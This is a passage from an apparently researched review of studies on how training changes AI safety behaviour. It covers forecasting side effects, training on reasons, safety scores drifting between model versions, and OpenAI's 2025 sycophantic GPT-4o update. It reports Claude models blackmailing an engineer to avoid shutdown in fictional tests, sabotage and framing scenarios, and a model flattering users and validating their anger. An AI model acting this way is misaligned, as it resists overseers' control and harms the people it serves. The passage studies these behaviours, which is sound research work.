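Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect open conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove risky training examples, models did better on the multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in simulated conversations was unclear.

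It is also unclear how well language models can make such forecasts without extra help. When Chen and colleagues simply asked leading models for a forecast, the models had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that leading models predict side effects better than people do. But their 6,575 datasets were designed to surprise human readers, which put the people at a disadvantage.

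All these methods forecast a trait's average strength. A developer might learn that a dataset will make a model more sycophantic, but not which of the model's honest answers will change.

### Training on reasons instead of cases

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how broadly safety training carries over. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured its average rate of misbehavior in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

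| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembles the tests least, since the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Yet it matched the results of 28 times as much test-like data, and the model trained on it also did best in a separate automated audit of its behavior. Training on test-like dilemmas had improved test results but not audit results. The model may have learned a shallow cue, which is to recognize that kind of scene.

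The quality of the explanations mattered most. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehavior rose to 19%. In other experiments, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This is good evidence that the improvement is broad, but not that it is durable. To test durability, the researchers continued training several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, and the better-prepared versions kept their advantage. But that later training also rewarded harmless behavior, so it supported what the model had already learned. The test doesn't show whether the improvement would survive fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the kind of update that weakened most refusals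 in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. The study also reports only average rates, which can hide flips in individual behaviors.

Earlier training can also change what a model learns from an update. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical fine-tuning but adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A forecast based only on the fine-tuning data would have been the same for both.

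### Safety scores across twelve models

Developers who rely on published models can't inspect what changed in each new version. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether safety scores carry over from one version to the next. They tested three successive versions each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. They asked each set of 200 questions with three prompt templates, making 180 evaluations in total.

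The scores changed by an average of 8.0 points between versions. Under the researchers' simplified assumptions, sampling noise alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points. In 19 of the 40 comparisons, the newer version scored lower.

Fan and colleagues did not keep the individual answers, so nobody can count how many changed from correct to wrong, but the average scores give a minimum. Qwen's truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between its second and third versions, so at least about half of the correct answers must have become wrong.

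That one fall in Qwen's score also accounts for the paper's finding that truthfulness declined by an average of 3.1 points per new version. Without it, truthfulness rose by an average of about 0.3 points. The models were small and four of the five benchmarks were modified, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The results do show that an earlier version's safety score is a poor substitute for testing the new version.

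### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Even a new test can miss a regression if it measures the wrong thing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release:

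| Evidence before release | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behavior | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not explicitly included it in the hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed the experts' impressions against the positive metrics and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

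Another clue was that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The user trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it also relied partly on users' approval, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in it.

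OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, go further by testing a new model in simulated everyday use. They estimated how often a model would misbehave after release more accurately than was possible with conversations chosen to provoke misbehavior. The method also worked with public chat data, so outside researchers could use it without a company's private records.
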